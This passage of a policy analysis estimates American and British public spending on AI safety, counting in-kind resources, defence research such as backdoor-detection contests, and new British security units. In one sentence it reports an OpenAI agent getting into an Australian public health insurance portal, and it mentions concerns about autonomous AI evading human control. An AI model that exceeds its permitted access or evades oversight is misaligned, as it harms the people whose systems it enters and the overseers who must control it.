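| 10 | $12.3m | $13.6m | 1.4 times | 0.9 times |
| 20 | $24.7m | $25.9m | 2.6 times | 1.7 times |

Kitware's description is consistent with ten or more teams, so defence agencies may well spend as much on general research into AI testing as CAISI spends on all its work. The estimate is uncertain because Kitware's contract may be unusually large or small, but even a programme with only five teams would be large compared with CAISI.

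This total may soon grow. In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation set out AI Forge, a university research plan for problems that matter for national security but that companies have little commercial reason to solve, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) lists three subjects familiar to safety institutes, which are how to interpret models, how to control them and how to make them withstand attacks. Projects would get $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, so ten would add $7.5 million to $30 million. But in June DARPA was only asking universities what they could do, which doesn't commit it to fund anything, so AI Forge should count as zero until it awards grants.

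CAISI can't direct any of this money, but the research does improve the methods available to it, provided that the results reach it.

### Whether the results reach civilian testers

TrojAI has the best record of the four. Its datasets are open to all researchers, and NIST hosts the public leaderboard, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. NIST has also released models that didn't meet the contest's standard, warning in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) that some may be poorly trained. In *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the programme's contractor Peraton counted more than 150 academic publications. Peraton has an interest in a high count, but anyone can look up the publications.

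NIST staff also helped write TrojAI's final report, so some of the people who know the programme best work in the same agency as CAISI. CAISI can easily learn from them, but that doesn't prove it has used their methods. If IARPA paid NIST for its part of the work, as agencies often do under the Economy Act, the same money could appear in both agencies' accounts.

According to Peraton, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, used TrojAI's datasets to develop defences that work like a firewall. TrojAI, an American intelligence programme, has therefore added a little to British capacity without appearing in any British budget.

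The nuclear classifier has spread less widely, partly because the NNSA can't publish everything behind it. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, so that others could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. It is unclear how many have done so. The classifier meets the disclosure test in one respect, because the NNSA's knowledge reached a company that could act on it and now helps to protect a public chatbot.

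The classifier helps one company filter conversations, but it doesn't help CAISI measure what a model knows about nuclear weapons when its safeguards are off. For that, CAISI would need the NNSA's test questions and experts to mark the answers, and neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has announced that CAISI received them from this project.

AI Quantified may eventually be more useful to CAISI than either, because it aims to improve every kind of test. DARPA planned from the start to work closely with NIST on it, and its researchers can publish mathematical results without revealing a weapon design or a way to attack a drone. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* (2026) lists CAISI among the agencies connected with AI Forge. SamSearch only summarises government notices, so this is weak evidence that CAISI helps choose the projects. If it does, it could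 steer some defence money towards the problems its own testers meet.

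## Britain's intelligence, defence and cyber agencies

British security agencies also work on AI, and the Budget of 28 October 2026 gave figures for some of that work. The Chancellor promised £335 million to other bodies for AI and security, on top of an extra £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury had announced most of the £335 million four days earlier, including £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £70 million for a centre to look for cyber weaknesses across the country, and £60 million for the National Cyber Shield. The Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security (2026).

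### What the Budget money pays for

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect and monitor biological threats |
| Rest of the biosecurity initiative | £65m | Wider biological surveillance, and medical countermeasures for the most worrying pathogens |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weak points in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
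| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Building AI agents that defend computer networks, with a £25m fund for British companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigating and responding to incidents involving rogue agents |

The NERV Centre will belong to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the branch of GCHQ that advises British organisations on cyber defence and helps them after serious attacks.

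The Treasury did not say how many years any of these sums cover, although in the same announcement it allocated £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. If the security money also covers three years, it comes to about £112 million a year, nearly twice AISI's £60 million budget line. Over four years it would be £84 million a year.

The Budget also contained £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, and Professional Security does not explain how that sum relates to the others. The £154 million probably includes the £70 million and the £60 million, since techUK's breakdown does not list it separately. That would leave £24 million for other things, perhaps including a new NCSC training centre in Manchester. If the sums were separate, the total for bodies other than AISI would be £489 million. The money seems to be new. techUK, which noticed that the Budget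 repackaged existing funds for quantum technology, described the money for AI security and cyber defence as new.

### How much of it is AI safety

The agent unit easily passes the purpose test. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI, the NCSC and the digital and culture department would develop ways to respond to and contain agent incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The unit will need those reports to know what to investigate. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, pointed out that it took months to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After a delay that long, a company may have deleted the records that an investigator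 would want.

Worry about advanced AI prompted the Cyber Shield, which uses AI mainly as a tool. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, proposed it in April 2026, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release. He wanted technology that could find and repair software flaws "at machine speed", according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. In a lecture at Bletchley Park in May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency had already drawn up a blueprint (SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026)). Asokan's *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (2026) reported that the NCSC and DSIT would develop the shield together, and that it would look for weaknesses in old systems and coordinate repairs across the country.

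In hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, civil servants used advanced models to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which the government then fixed. Fixing a flaw protects a hospital from attackers whether or not they use AI, and Britain would need better cyber defences even if AI stopped improving. The NCSC handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the year before Jarvis spoke, twice as many as the year before that, and hostile states were behind most of them.

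The best argument for counting the Cyber Shield as AI safety capacity is that advanced models now cause some of the cyber damage. In autumn 2026, flaws in the widely used programming language PHP disrupted websites around the world and temporarily took 32 British government services offline, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. OpenAI's technology had discovered the flaws, and NCSC experts worked with the company to contain the effects. If AI finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them, faster repair reduces the harm from AI, as safeguards on the models do.

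The same argument applies to the biosecurity money. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, says that of all the ways people could misuse AI, he gives most weight to its potential to help with biological weapons, although this has not yet happened. Surveillance that catches an outbreak early would limit the damage from a pathogen designed with AI's help, but it would also limit the damage from a natural pandemic, which is enough to justify the spending. Anyone who counts this money as AI safety because AI may make biological attacks easier should also count the Cyber Shield, since AI already helps cyberattackers.

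It would be more consistent to count only the part of each programme that tests the AI it relies on. An agent that can change a power station's software needs a lot of testing before it is allowed to do so. James Mackay of the training company MetaCompliance said that nobody yet knew how far the Cyber Shield's tools would act without human oversight. Part of the £60 million will go on planning a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies could try such tools under supervision. Some of this work is AI assurance in the full sense. The Treasury didn't say how much, but a tenth of the funding for the four programmes other than the agent unit, or about £30 million, seems a generous guess.

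| What counts as AI safety | Total | A year, if over three years | Compared with AISI's extra £120m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only work on AI systems that misbehave | £40m | £13m | 0.3 times |
| The same, plus a tenth of the other programmes for testing the AI they use | £70m | £23m | 0.6 times |
| Everything that defends against threats that AI may make worse | £335m | £112m | 2.8 times |
| The same, plus the remaining £24m for cyber defence | £359m | £120m | 3.0 times |

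The loosest definition gives a total nine times that of the strictest. For a claim about underinvestment in AI safety, I would use the £70 million figure, although most of the uncertainty is in the unpublished £30 million. A minister who wanted to show that Britain takes AI risks seriously could cite £359 million without misstating the sums.

The Sovereign AI Unit's procurement scheme could also contribute. It pays companies to develop products that the government needs, and in October the Treasury extended it to "AI security, assurance and safe adoption" as well as health and care. The Treasury put the new money at £60 million and techUK put it at £80 million. The higher figure is probably the final one, since it fits the £140 million that the Budget gave the unit. If a quarter of the £80 million went to assurance, that would be £20 million, but the government could also spend nearly all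 of it on health care. techUK noted that the government's plan to develop independent AI assurance companies, which the scheme might support, has no dedicated funding.

### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre on 13 October 2026 in his annual speech on threats to Britain. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him as saying it would produce "all-source assessments" that "separate the bluster from the realities". An all-source assessment combines secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages and reports from informants, with public information. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reported that MI5 had launched the centre earlier that year and based it at its London headquarters.

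The centre draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which summarised Politico. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* named only the NCSC and the National Crime Agency as partners. AISI's part could therefore range from a few people working full-time at MI5 to a few who send reports and answer questions.

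MI5 has already set up two similar centres, one for terrorism and one for threats from foreign states. McCallum said the new one should look at emerging trends and help the government rank kinds of AI threat, but that the government would decide how to respond. He also wanted to stop departments from giving conflicting assessments, according to El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language account of Politico's report. Without such a centre, the Home Office might treat AI-designed pathogens as an urgent danger while the health department treated them as a distant one, and ministers would have to guess which was right.

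Some of the centre's work passes the purpose test. MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to plan attacks and scout targets, which is misuse of AI. McCallum also spoke about alignment, a subject he had already raised in October 2025, when he said that MI5 needed to examine the risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). But a centre that assesses threats doesn't test models itself, so it has to rely on an organisation that does, most obviously AISI.

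In return, MI5 can tell AISI what dangerous people are trying to do. AISI's testers have to imagine how someone planning an attack would use a chatbot, and they may guess wrong. If MI5 found that plotters mostly ask for help with surveying a building, and hardly ever for recipes, AISI could design more tests about surveying buildings. McCallum's concern about "comparatively low sophistication actors" also implies a test of whether a model helps a novice more than an internet search would. AISI could do some of this work without MI5, but it would know less about which novices to imitate.

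MI5 has not said how many people work at the centre or what it costs. If it had 30 people at £150,000 each, including overheads, it would cost £4.5 million a year. Perhaps a third of that would go on questions about what AI systems can do, and the rest on questions about the people who use them, so the centre would add about £1.5 million to a British total. If three of the 30 were on loan from AISI at AISI's expense, AISI's budget would already include £450,000 of the £4.5 million, and about 3% of AISI's technical staff would be away from testing models.

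The public may learn little about the centre's conclusions. MI5's terrorism centre does most of its work in secret, but it sets the national terrorism threat level, which the government publishes. McCallum did not promise a similar public level for AI threats, which would be crude but would meet the disclosure test better than publishing nothing.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 as a partnership, with an initial £8.22 million. Its government partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Foreign Office, DSIT, AISI and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The other partners at launch were the Alan Turing Institute, the universities of Oxford and Queen's Belfast, and Plexal, a company that runs programmes for technology start-ups. Ministers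 wanted companies to add money later.

LASR studies how attackers could subvert AI systems, for example by poisoning training data, and how AI could change cyberattacks, for example through agents that break into networks on their own. AISI researches both subjects, so LASR passes the purpose test more clearly than anything in the October Budget except the agent unit.

If LASR's £8.22 million covers three years, it comes to £2.7 million a year, less than 5% of AISI's budget line. Even if it were all spent in one year, it would be only about 14%. It would pay for roughly 18 researchers for three years at £150,000 each. LASR has therefore probably been more useful for bringing together people from secret and academic laboratories than for the research its money can buy. A university researcher who has never worked for the government may not know which attacks worry GCHQ, and GCHQ can't easily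 recruit someone who wants to publish.

LASR's output is hard to separate from that of its partners. Universities publish under their own names, and classified work by GCHQ or Dstl may never be published. The Turing Institute also worked with AISI and Anthropic on the study of poisoned training data, which used Isambard-AI. If LASR money had paid for any of the Turing's part, LASR, AISI and the Turing could all count the same paper as theirs. The £8.22 million may also include money that DSIT or AISI had already set aside for such research, though there is no public evidence that AISI provided much of it.

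### Assurance at the defence laboratory

Dstl tests military technology and advises the armed forces on it. Its work on AI assurance is about what evidence would show a commander that a system is good enough to use. In 2021 it published a short guide to the subject for readers without technical training. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published a policy on dependable AI, which makes specific people responsible for a system's risks throughout its life.

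Most military assurance, like DARPA's SABER programme, which tests attacks on battlefield AI, has to account for what an enemy might do. For example, engineers train a drone detector on the radio signals of known drones, and it may score very well on those, but an enemy can change the signal. Liam Hutcheson of MyDefence, which makes counter-drone equipment, said in his comments on the Budget that existing detection systems may not recognise the signals soldiers now meet. Testers therefore have to measure how a detector responds to unfamiliar signals, in particular whether it raises an alarm or reports that nothing is there.

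A broad count could be misleading. For example, if the army spent 2% of the Budget's £400 million for army drone technology on testing the drones' AI, that £8 million would nearly match LASR's whole initial budget, but hardly any of it would concern the models that AISI studies.

Dstl's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons may be more useful to AISI than its AI assurance. Its scientists at Porton Down in Wiltshire have studied these weapons for decades to defend against them. They could tell AISI whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, just as scientists from American nuclear laboratories can check answers for CAISI. If five Dstl specialists each gave AISI one day a week, that would equal one full-time person, worth about £150,000 a year, although their knowledge has no market price. Neither organisation has published how often they work together in this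 way.

### One account for three agencies

Parliament funds MI5, MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and GCHQ through the Single Intelligence Account, which totals roughly £4 billion a year and also covers the NCSC's ordinary budget. The government publishes the total, but not how much the agencies spend on AI or on making AI safe.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees more detail in private, but removes figures that could help a hostile state from its published reports. The National Audit Office also audits the agencies' accounts. These outside bodies check the spending, but they can't tell the public whether it includes £2 million or £50 million for testing AI models.

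A small share of such a large account would matter a great deal for AI safety.

| Share of a £4 billion account | Sum a year | Compared with AISI's £60m line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £4m | 7% |
| 0.5% | £20m | 33% |
| 1% | £40m | 67% |
| 2% | £80m | 133% |

Nothing public shows which row is closest, and rising pension costs or a new building could hide a change of £40 million from one year to the next. According to CyberScoop, Keast-Butler said GCHQ had spent months building defences around AI agents. Its staff had to find out what agents can do and how they fail, so GCHQ must spend something on assessing advanced models. But they would have done most of this work in order to use the agents.

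MI5's older partnership with the Turing Institute shows the same problem. MI5 wanted the institute's expertise to help develop its own AI tools. An official searching the agencies' accounts for "AI" would find both this partnership and the new threat centre. Part of the centre passes the purpose test, but the partnership fails it, even though it might make MI5 better at sorting through evidence.

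The Budget's sums are therefore unusual because they reveal spending that would ordinarily stay inside the combined account. The £70 million for the NERV Centre is public because the Chancellor chose to announce it. If GCHQ had paid for the centre from its existing budget, nobody outside would know the cost. More announcements in later years could make British spending seem to grow even if the agencies had only moved money from secret lines to public ones. A comparison between two years should leave out the combined account in both unless the agencies publish a figure for each.

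### Whether the agencies help AISI

McCallum said that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ were "working closely" with AISI, partly to keep "the capability edge" over people who mean Britain harm. "Working closely" could mean that the agencies give AISI's testers intelligence, or that AISI gives the agencies test results. The difference matters for AISI's capacity, because a GCHQ briefing on new hacking methods saves AISI work, while an urgent question from MI5 about a new model creates work, even if answering it is more useful than AISI's other work.

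The agencies can also give the government a second source of information on advanced models. The NCSC dealt with OpenAI directly over the PHP flaws. GCHQ has shared intelligence with the NSA since the 1940s, so it might learn about an unreleased American model while AISI can't test it. AISI was in that position with Mythos 5.1 for a time, but nobody has reported that GCHQ learned about the model then. If it had, the findings might have reached ministers without AISI's staff being allowed to see them, so AISI couldn't have used them in its research.

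There is no public sign that the agencies pay AISI for tests. They may do so in future, since AISI has skills that the agent unit will need. If the unit paid AISI £5 million a year to analyse incidents, AISI could hire about 30 more people at £150,000 each. The British total should still count the £5 million only once, because the unit's £40 million would already include it. AISI would gain real capacity, but the unit would choose the questions it worked on with that money.

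Competition for staff may be the largest effect in the next few years. The Cyber Shield, the NERV Centre and the agent unit together have £170 million. If they spend half of it on staff over three years, at £150,000 a year each, they will employ about 190 people, almost twice AISI's technical staff, and will want many of the same skills. AISI can attract researchers with early access to the most advanced models and a chance to publish. The intelligence agencies can offer problems that nobody else is allowed to see, but an engineer with an offer from a technology company may not wait to be vetted.

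Staff also move from the agencies to AISI, which appointed Adam Beaumont from GCHQ. Such moves help the new employer but don't increase the government's total number of experts. The only item in the Budget's security package whose main purpose is to add new people is the Manchester centre, which is supposed to train government cyber and AI experts. The Treasury did not give its cost or the number of people it will train. Even if it opens in 2027, its first graduates will probably arrive after the new bodies have tried to fill most of their posts.

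## The totals recounted for the United States and Britain

The sums from the seven cases can go into one yearly account for each country. Each account below has three totals. The first is the institute's budget line. The second, the institute total, adds the in-kind resources the institute uses, valued at replacement cost. The third, the national total, also adds partner, defence and intelligence work that passes the purpose test, whether or not the institute can direct it.

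The low figure for each total is the sum of the low ends of the separate estimates, and the high figure is the sum of the high ends, so the true total probably lies well inside the range. A blank cell means that a resource has value but no usable price. The decimal places let readers check the addition, but most of the estimates are much less precise than the decimals imply.

### Britain

The British account covers the financial year 2027/28, when AISI should be receiving part of an extra £120 million on top of its planned £60 million. The extra money adds £30 million to £40 million a year, depending on how many years it is spread over.

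| Britain, 2027/28 | Low (£m) | High (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned allocation to AISI | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Share of the extra £120m | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Total: budget line | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Time on Isambard-AI | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| Free use of companies' models, and their engineers' time | 0 | 3.1 |
| Specialists lent by the defence laboratory, Dstl | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unreleased models and classified knowledge | | |
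| Total: institute | 92.9 | 112.8 |
| Other backers' share of the Alignment Project | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Testing the AI used in the other October security programmes | 0 | 10.0 |
| Assurance bought through the Sovereign AI Unit's procurement scheme | 0 | 6.7 |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | 0 | 2.7 |
| MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre | 1.5 | 1.5 |
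| AI safety work inside the intelligence agencies' combined account | | |
| Total: national | 110.0 | 160.5 |

In-kind resources, mostly computer time, add 3% to 13% to AISI's budget line. When the work of other bodies is also counted, the national total is 22% to 61% higher than the budget line.

The choice of definition changes the total more than any of the in-kind items does. If the table included all £335 million of the October security money for bodies other than AISI, the national total would be roughly £180 million to £250 million.

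### The United States

The American account uses fiscal 2026. Congress had passed none of the regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when that year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). CAISI's $10 million was the same in fiscal 2024 and 2025, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported, so inflation has reduced its real value.

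NIST, CAISI's parent body, has more money for AI than CAISI does. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, and allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. If the $10 million is part of the $55 million, NIST has at least $45 million for its other AI work. Some of that work is on how to test AI, and some is on how to use it in factories. The table uses an assumed range of a tenth to a half for the share of this money that passes the purpose test.

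| United States, fiscal 2026 | Low ($m) | High ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for CAISI | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Half of the technology loan | 0 | 5.0 |
| Total: budget line | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Staff time from the TRAINS Taskforce | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Free use of companies' models, and their engineers' time | 0 | 4.1 |
| Time on public supercomputers | | |
| Unreleased models and classified knowledge | | |
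| Total: institute | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| NIST's other work on testing AI | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| NIST's consortium of companies and universities | 0 | 0 |
| NSA staff reviewing models | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| DARPA's AI Quantified, and nuclear specialists at the NNSA | 7.4 | 25.9 |
| The NSA's benchmark, computing and other testing costs | | |
| Total: national | 22.5 | 73.5 |

The consortium's zero is probably too low, and the range for AI Quantified covers five to twenty research teams.

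A fuller count changes the American figure much more than the British one. The American national total is 2.3 to 4.9 times CAISI's budget line. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's line for 2027/28 is 9 to 12 times CAISI's, but Britain's national total is about 3 to 6.5 times the American one. The comparison pairs low figures with low and high with high. Much of American safety work therefore happens outside CAISI, the body that foreign observers compare with AISI.

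### Large resources and decisive ones

The four tests explain why two resources that cost the same may not be equally useful to an institute.

| Resource | Purpose | Double counting | Control by the institute | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI time | AISI's share passes | The £1.5bn covers every user | Strong | AISI's partners publish papers |
| Unreleased models | Passes | AISI and CAISI pay for part of the exchange in staff time | Weak | System cards and some reports |
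| Lent staff | Specialists pass, administrators only partly | The host's budget often covers the salary | Weak, as the lender can recall them | Little |
| Alignment Project | Passes | AISI's own share is in its line | Partial | Good |
| NSA reviews | Pass | The same people may serve on TRAINS | None for CAISI | None so far |
| DARPA, IARPA and NNSA work | AI Quantified and TrojAI pass, SABER fails | NIST may receive some of the money | None | Good for TrojAI, partial for the nuclear classifier |
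| British security agencies | The agent unit passes, most of the rest fails | The unit may pay AISI for tests | None | Little |

The largest items beyond the two budget lines, such as AI Quantified and the agent unit, are mostly ones that the institutes don't direct.

AISI's budget line plus the computer time, a rough measure of what it can direct, comes to between 68% and 84% of Britain's national total. CAISI's budget line is between 20% and 44% of the American total. Britain's advantage over the United States is larger by this measure than by national totals.

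Asking what an institute would do without each resource is a better way to identify the decisive ones. If AISI lost its time on Isambard-AI, it could rent the equivalent for £3 million to £10 million a year, well within the increase it received in October. It would lose some convenience and perhaps a few months. But it could not use any of its £100 million to replace access to unreleased models, even though the free usage that comes with that access is worth at most about £2 million. CAISI's nuclear contacts are similar. A day a month from a weapons scientist costs about $14,000 a year, but without it CAISI might not know whether a model's answer was dangerous.

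Congress could make the government's access to AI models more secure. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, a wider scope than the June executive order's. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the NSA would have the access, so CAISI might gain little.

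### Counting the builders by the same rule

Critics compare safety spending with government spending on building and using AI. If the safety total includes free computers and lent staff, the total for building and using AI has to include them too.

The broadest American count is in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress on federal computing research. It includes spending on research mainly about AI and an estimate of how much of the research in other fields, such as robotics and data analysis, contributes to AI. The total was an estimated $4.19 billion in fiscal 2025, of which $3.34 billion was outside the Pentagon. For fiscal 2026 the president requested $2.82 billion, including $2.19 billion outside the Pentagon. The 2025 figures are the better guide because they are based on the sums Congress enacted, not on a request.

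The $3.34 billion is a generous measure of spending on building AI. The National Institutes of Health account for $1.26 billion of it, and three-quarters of that is research in other fields that the agency judges relevant to AI. A biologist who uses AI to sort images of cells, for example, isn't building AI in the sense that worries safety researchers. Counting only the research that agencies classify as mainly about AI gives $1.60 billion outside the Pentagon.

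Those figures leave out some of the newest money. The White House budget for fiscal 2027 requests $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The money would go to a new Energy Department office that coordinates the department's part in the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to promote American dominance in AI, including through its use in government science. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out that the request is outside the department's headline budget because it would reuse money Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects. Comparing headline budgets would therefore miss it, along with AISI's time on Isambard-AI.

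Counted the same way, the $1.2 billion for those supercomputers comes to $240 million a year before running costs if they last five years. The money has only been requested, and the House spending bill gave the new office nothing, although it gave the department's Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the president requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The department has already started on other parts of the mission, and in April FedScoop reported a call for research proposals worth more than $293 million.

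Scientific American noted that the Genesis Mission had no defined budget when the White House announced it in November 2025. Much of its cost is probably the time of scientists whose salaries the national laboratories already pay. This staff time is equivalent to the TRAINS Taskforce, but for building AI, and it is likely to be much larger. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, joined the mission in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

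#### The Pentagon's request

Defence money could far exceed all of this. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons. Of that, $46 billion is for a multi-year plan to build government-owned AI infrastructure.

Congress may never approve the $46 billion. The administration sought it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported in November that the Senate's bill moved part of the request into ordinary appropriations, but listed no replacement for the AI infrastructure money. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a headline in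 Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Without the $46 billion, the request for AI and command systems is $12.5 billion, part of which would buy equipment and software that have little to do with AI.

Double counting is a risk here too. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", which includes the same $46 billion. Most of the remainder is $53.6 billion, which DefenseScoop (2026) described as funding for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Drone airframes and supply trucks are not AI, so most of that sum should be left out under the purpose test. The same strict standard kept SABER out of the safety total.

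#### Britain's builders

Britain has no equivalent of the American research report, so its total has to be added up from separate announcements. The AI Opportunities Action Plan's £2 billion, less AISI's £240 million, comes to £440 million a year. The two parts of the October package that deal with British AI companies and the wider use of AI total £268 million by techUK's figures, or £89 million a year over three years. UKRI's £1.6 billion would add another £400 million a year if none of it overlaps with the rest. The total is therefore about £530 million to £930 million a year, excluding defence AI, for which there is no usable British figure.

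AI start-ups also get free computer time. The first six companies to receive supercomputer time from the Sovereign AI Unit could each get up to a million GPU-hours on the public machines, according to the University of Bristol. At £2 an hour, six full awards would be worth £12 million, more than the high estimate for a year of AISI's computer time. Companies in which the unit invests also get visa decisions within a working day, and ten free visas each to start with. AISI has to recruit abroad for the same skills, but nobody has announced a similar offer for it.

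### The break-even sum

The break-even sum is the amount of uncounted safety work that would bring safety money to a chosen share of the money for building AI. It is

*U* = *t* × *B* − *L*,

where *B* is the yearly money for building AI, *t* the chosen share and *L* the safety institute's budget line. With CAISI's $15 million, including the loan, and a target of 5%, the results depend heavily on *B*.

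| What counts as building AI | Money a year | $15m as a share | Uncounted work needed for 5% | Multiple of the $15m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mainly about AI, outside the Pentagon | $1.60bn | 0.94% | $65m | 4 |
| All AI-related research outside the Pentagon | $3.34bn | 0.45% | $152m | 10 |
| All federal AI-related research | $4.19bn | 0.36% | $195m | 13 |
| Non-Pentagon research plus the Pentagon's $12.5bn request | $15.8bn | 0.09% | $777m | 52 |

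The last row leaves the Pentagon's research out of the first part of the sum because some of it may already be counted in the $12.5 billion. If Congress approved the $46 billion and the Pentagon spread it over five years, the base would grow by another $9.2 billion a year. Uncounted safety work would then have to be about 80 times CAISI's line.

The uncounted work in the American account above totals between $12 million and $59 million. That is one to four times the line, and the second row of the table requires ten times. Adding university research would narrow the gap. The National Science Foundation (NSF) requested $285 million for AI in its computer science directorate for fiscal 2026. If 6% to 15% of that went to making AI robust or trustworthy, as the Federation of American Scientists' older sample of grants suggests, it would add $17 million to $43 million, bringing the total to between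 $30 million and $101 million. That is still short of the $152 million required, and the higher estimate includes research on privacy and fairness that the purpose test might exclude.

### The share claim

The recount still supports the claim that safety gets too small a share in the United States, though the usual figure for that share is too low. The national total for safety is between 0.7% and 2.2% of AI-related research outside the Pentagon, or up to 3.5% with the university grants included. It could reach about 7% on the strictest definition of building AI and the most generous definition of safety. If defence AI is added to the research that safety is compared with, no plausible estimate of safety work gets near 1% unless the secret NSA costs are enormous.

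Defenders of the government could fairly object that the comparison includes defence on one side but leaves it out on the other, since the table gives no cost for the NSA's benchmark. But to reach 5% with the Pentagon's request included, the NSA and other secret programmes would have to spend around $700 million a year on testing AI for safety, about 140 times the high estimate for the cost of the NSA's model reviewers. The NSA has announced nothing that suggests a programme of that size.

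Britain's position is very different from that of the United States. AISI's budget line for 2027/28 is between 10% and 19% of the £530 million to £930 million for building and using AI, and the national total is between 12% and 30%. The exact figure depends on whether UKRI's money counts as spending on building and using AI. Including British defence AI would lower these percentages, but even if it added £1 billion a year, the national total would still be at least 5%.

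There is no agreed standard for how large these shares should be. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in the journal *Science* that companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which would make safety money at least half as large as the rest. Britain would fall short of that standard, and the United States would miss it by a factor of more than ten. Someone who thinks safety testing costs little compared with building models could reasonably be satisfied with 5%, which Britain exceeds and the United States doesn't.

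### The capacity claim

The institute total matters more than the national total for the claim about capacity. CAISI's total is at most about $20 million, or $1.2 million per task if spread evenly over the seventeen tasks in the AI Action Plan.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to recruit testers who can earn far more in industry. Representative Jay Obernolte said CAISI needs close to $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he had earlier proposed that amount in an amendment to his own bill, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

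Obernolte's figure is a politician's estimate and may be wrong by tens of millions. Even so, in-kind resources (free usage, engineers' time and lent staff) add at most $5 million, far less than the $85 million gap between $15 million and $100 million. The whole national total, including research that CAISI can't direct, is also below $100 million. If the need is $20 million, the sum in the House science committee's bill, CAISI may already be close to it in a good year. But that sum came from a spending ceiling, and nobody has presented it as an estimate of need.

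The NIST laboratories that CAISI draws on may also lose funding. NIST puts their fiscal 2026 funding at $844 million. For 2027, the president requested $729 million and the House proposed $725 million, a cut of 14%. CAISI uses the expertise of laboratory staff without paying for it, so a cut there would reduce its capacity without changing its budget line. For NIST as a whole, the Senate's bill provides $1.1 billion, more than the $854 million the president requested but less than the House's $1.3 billion. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, doesn't include a sum for CAISI.

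Larger in-kind resources would also do nothing about the lack of influence over decisions that Transformer described.

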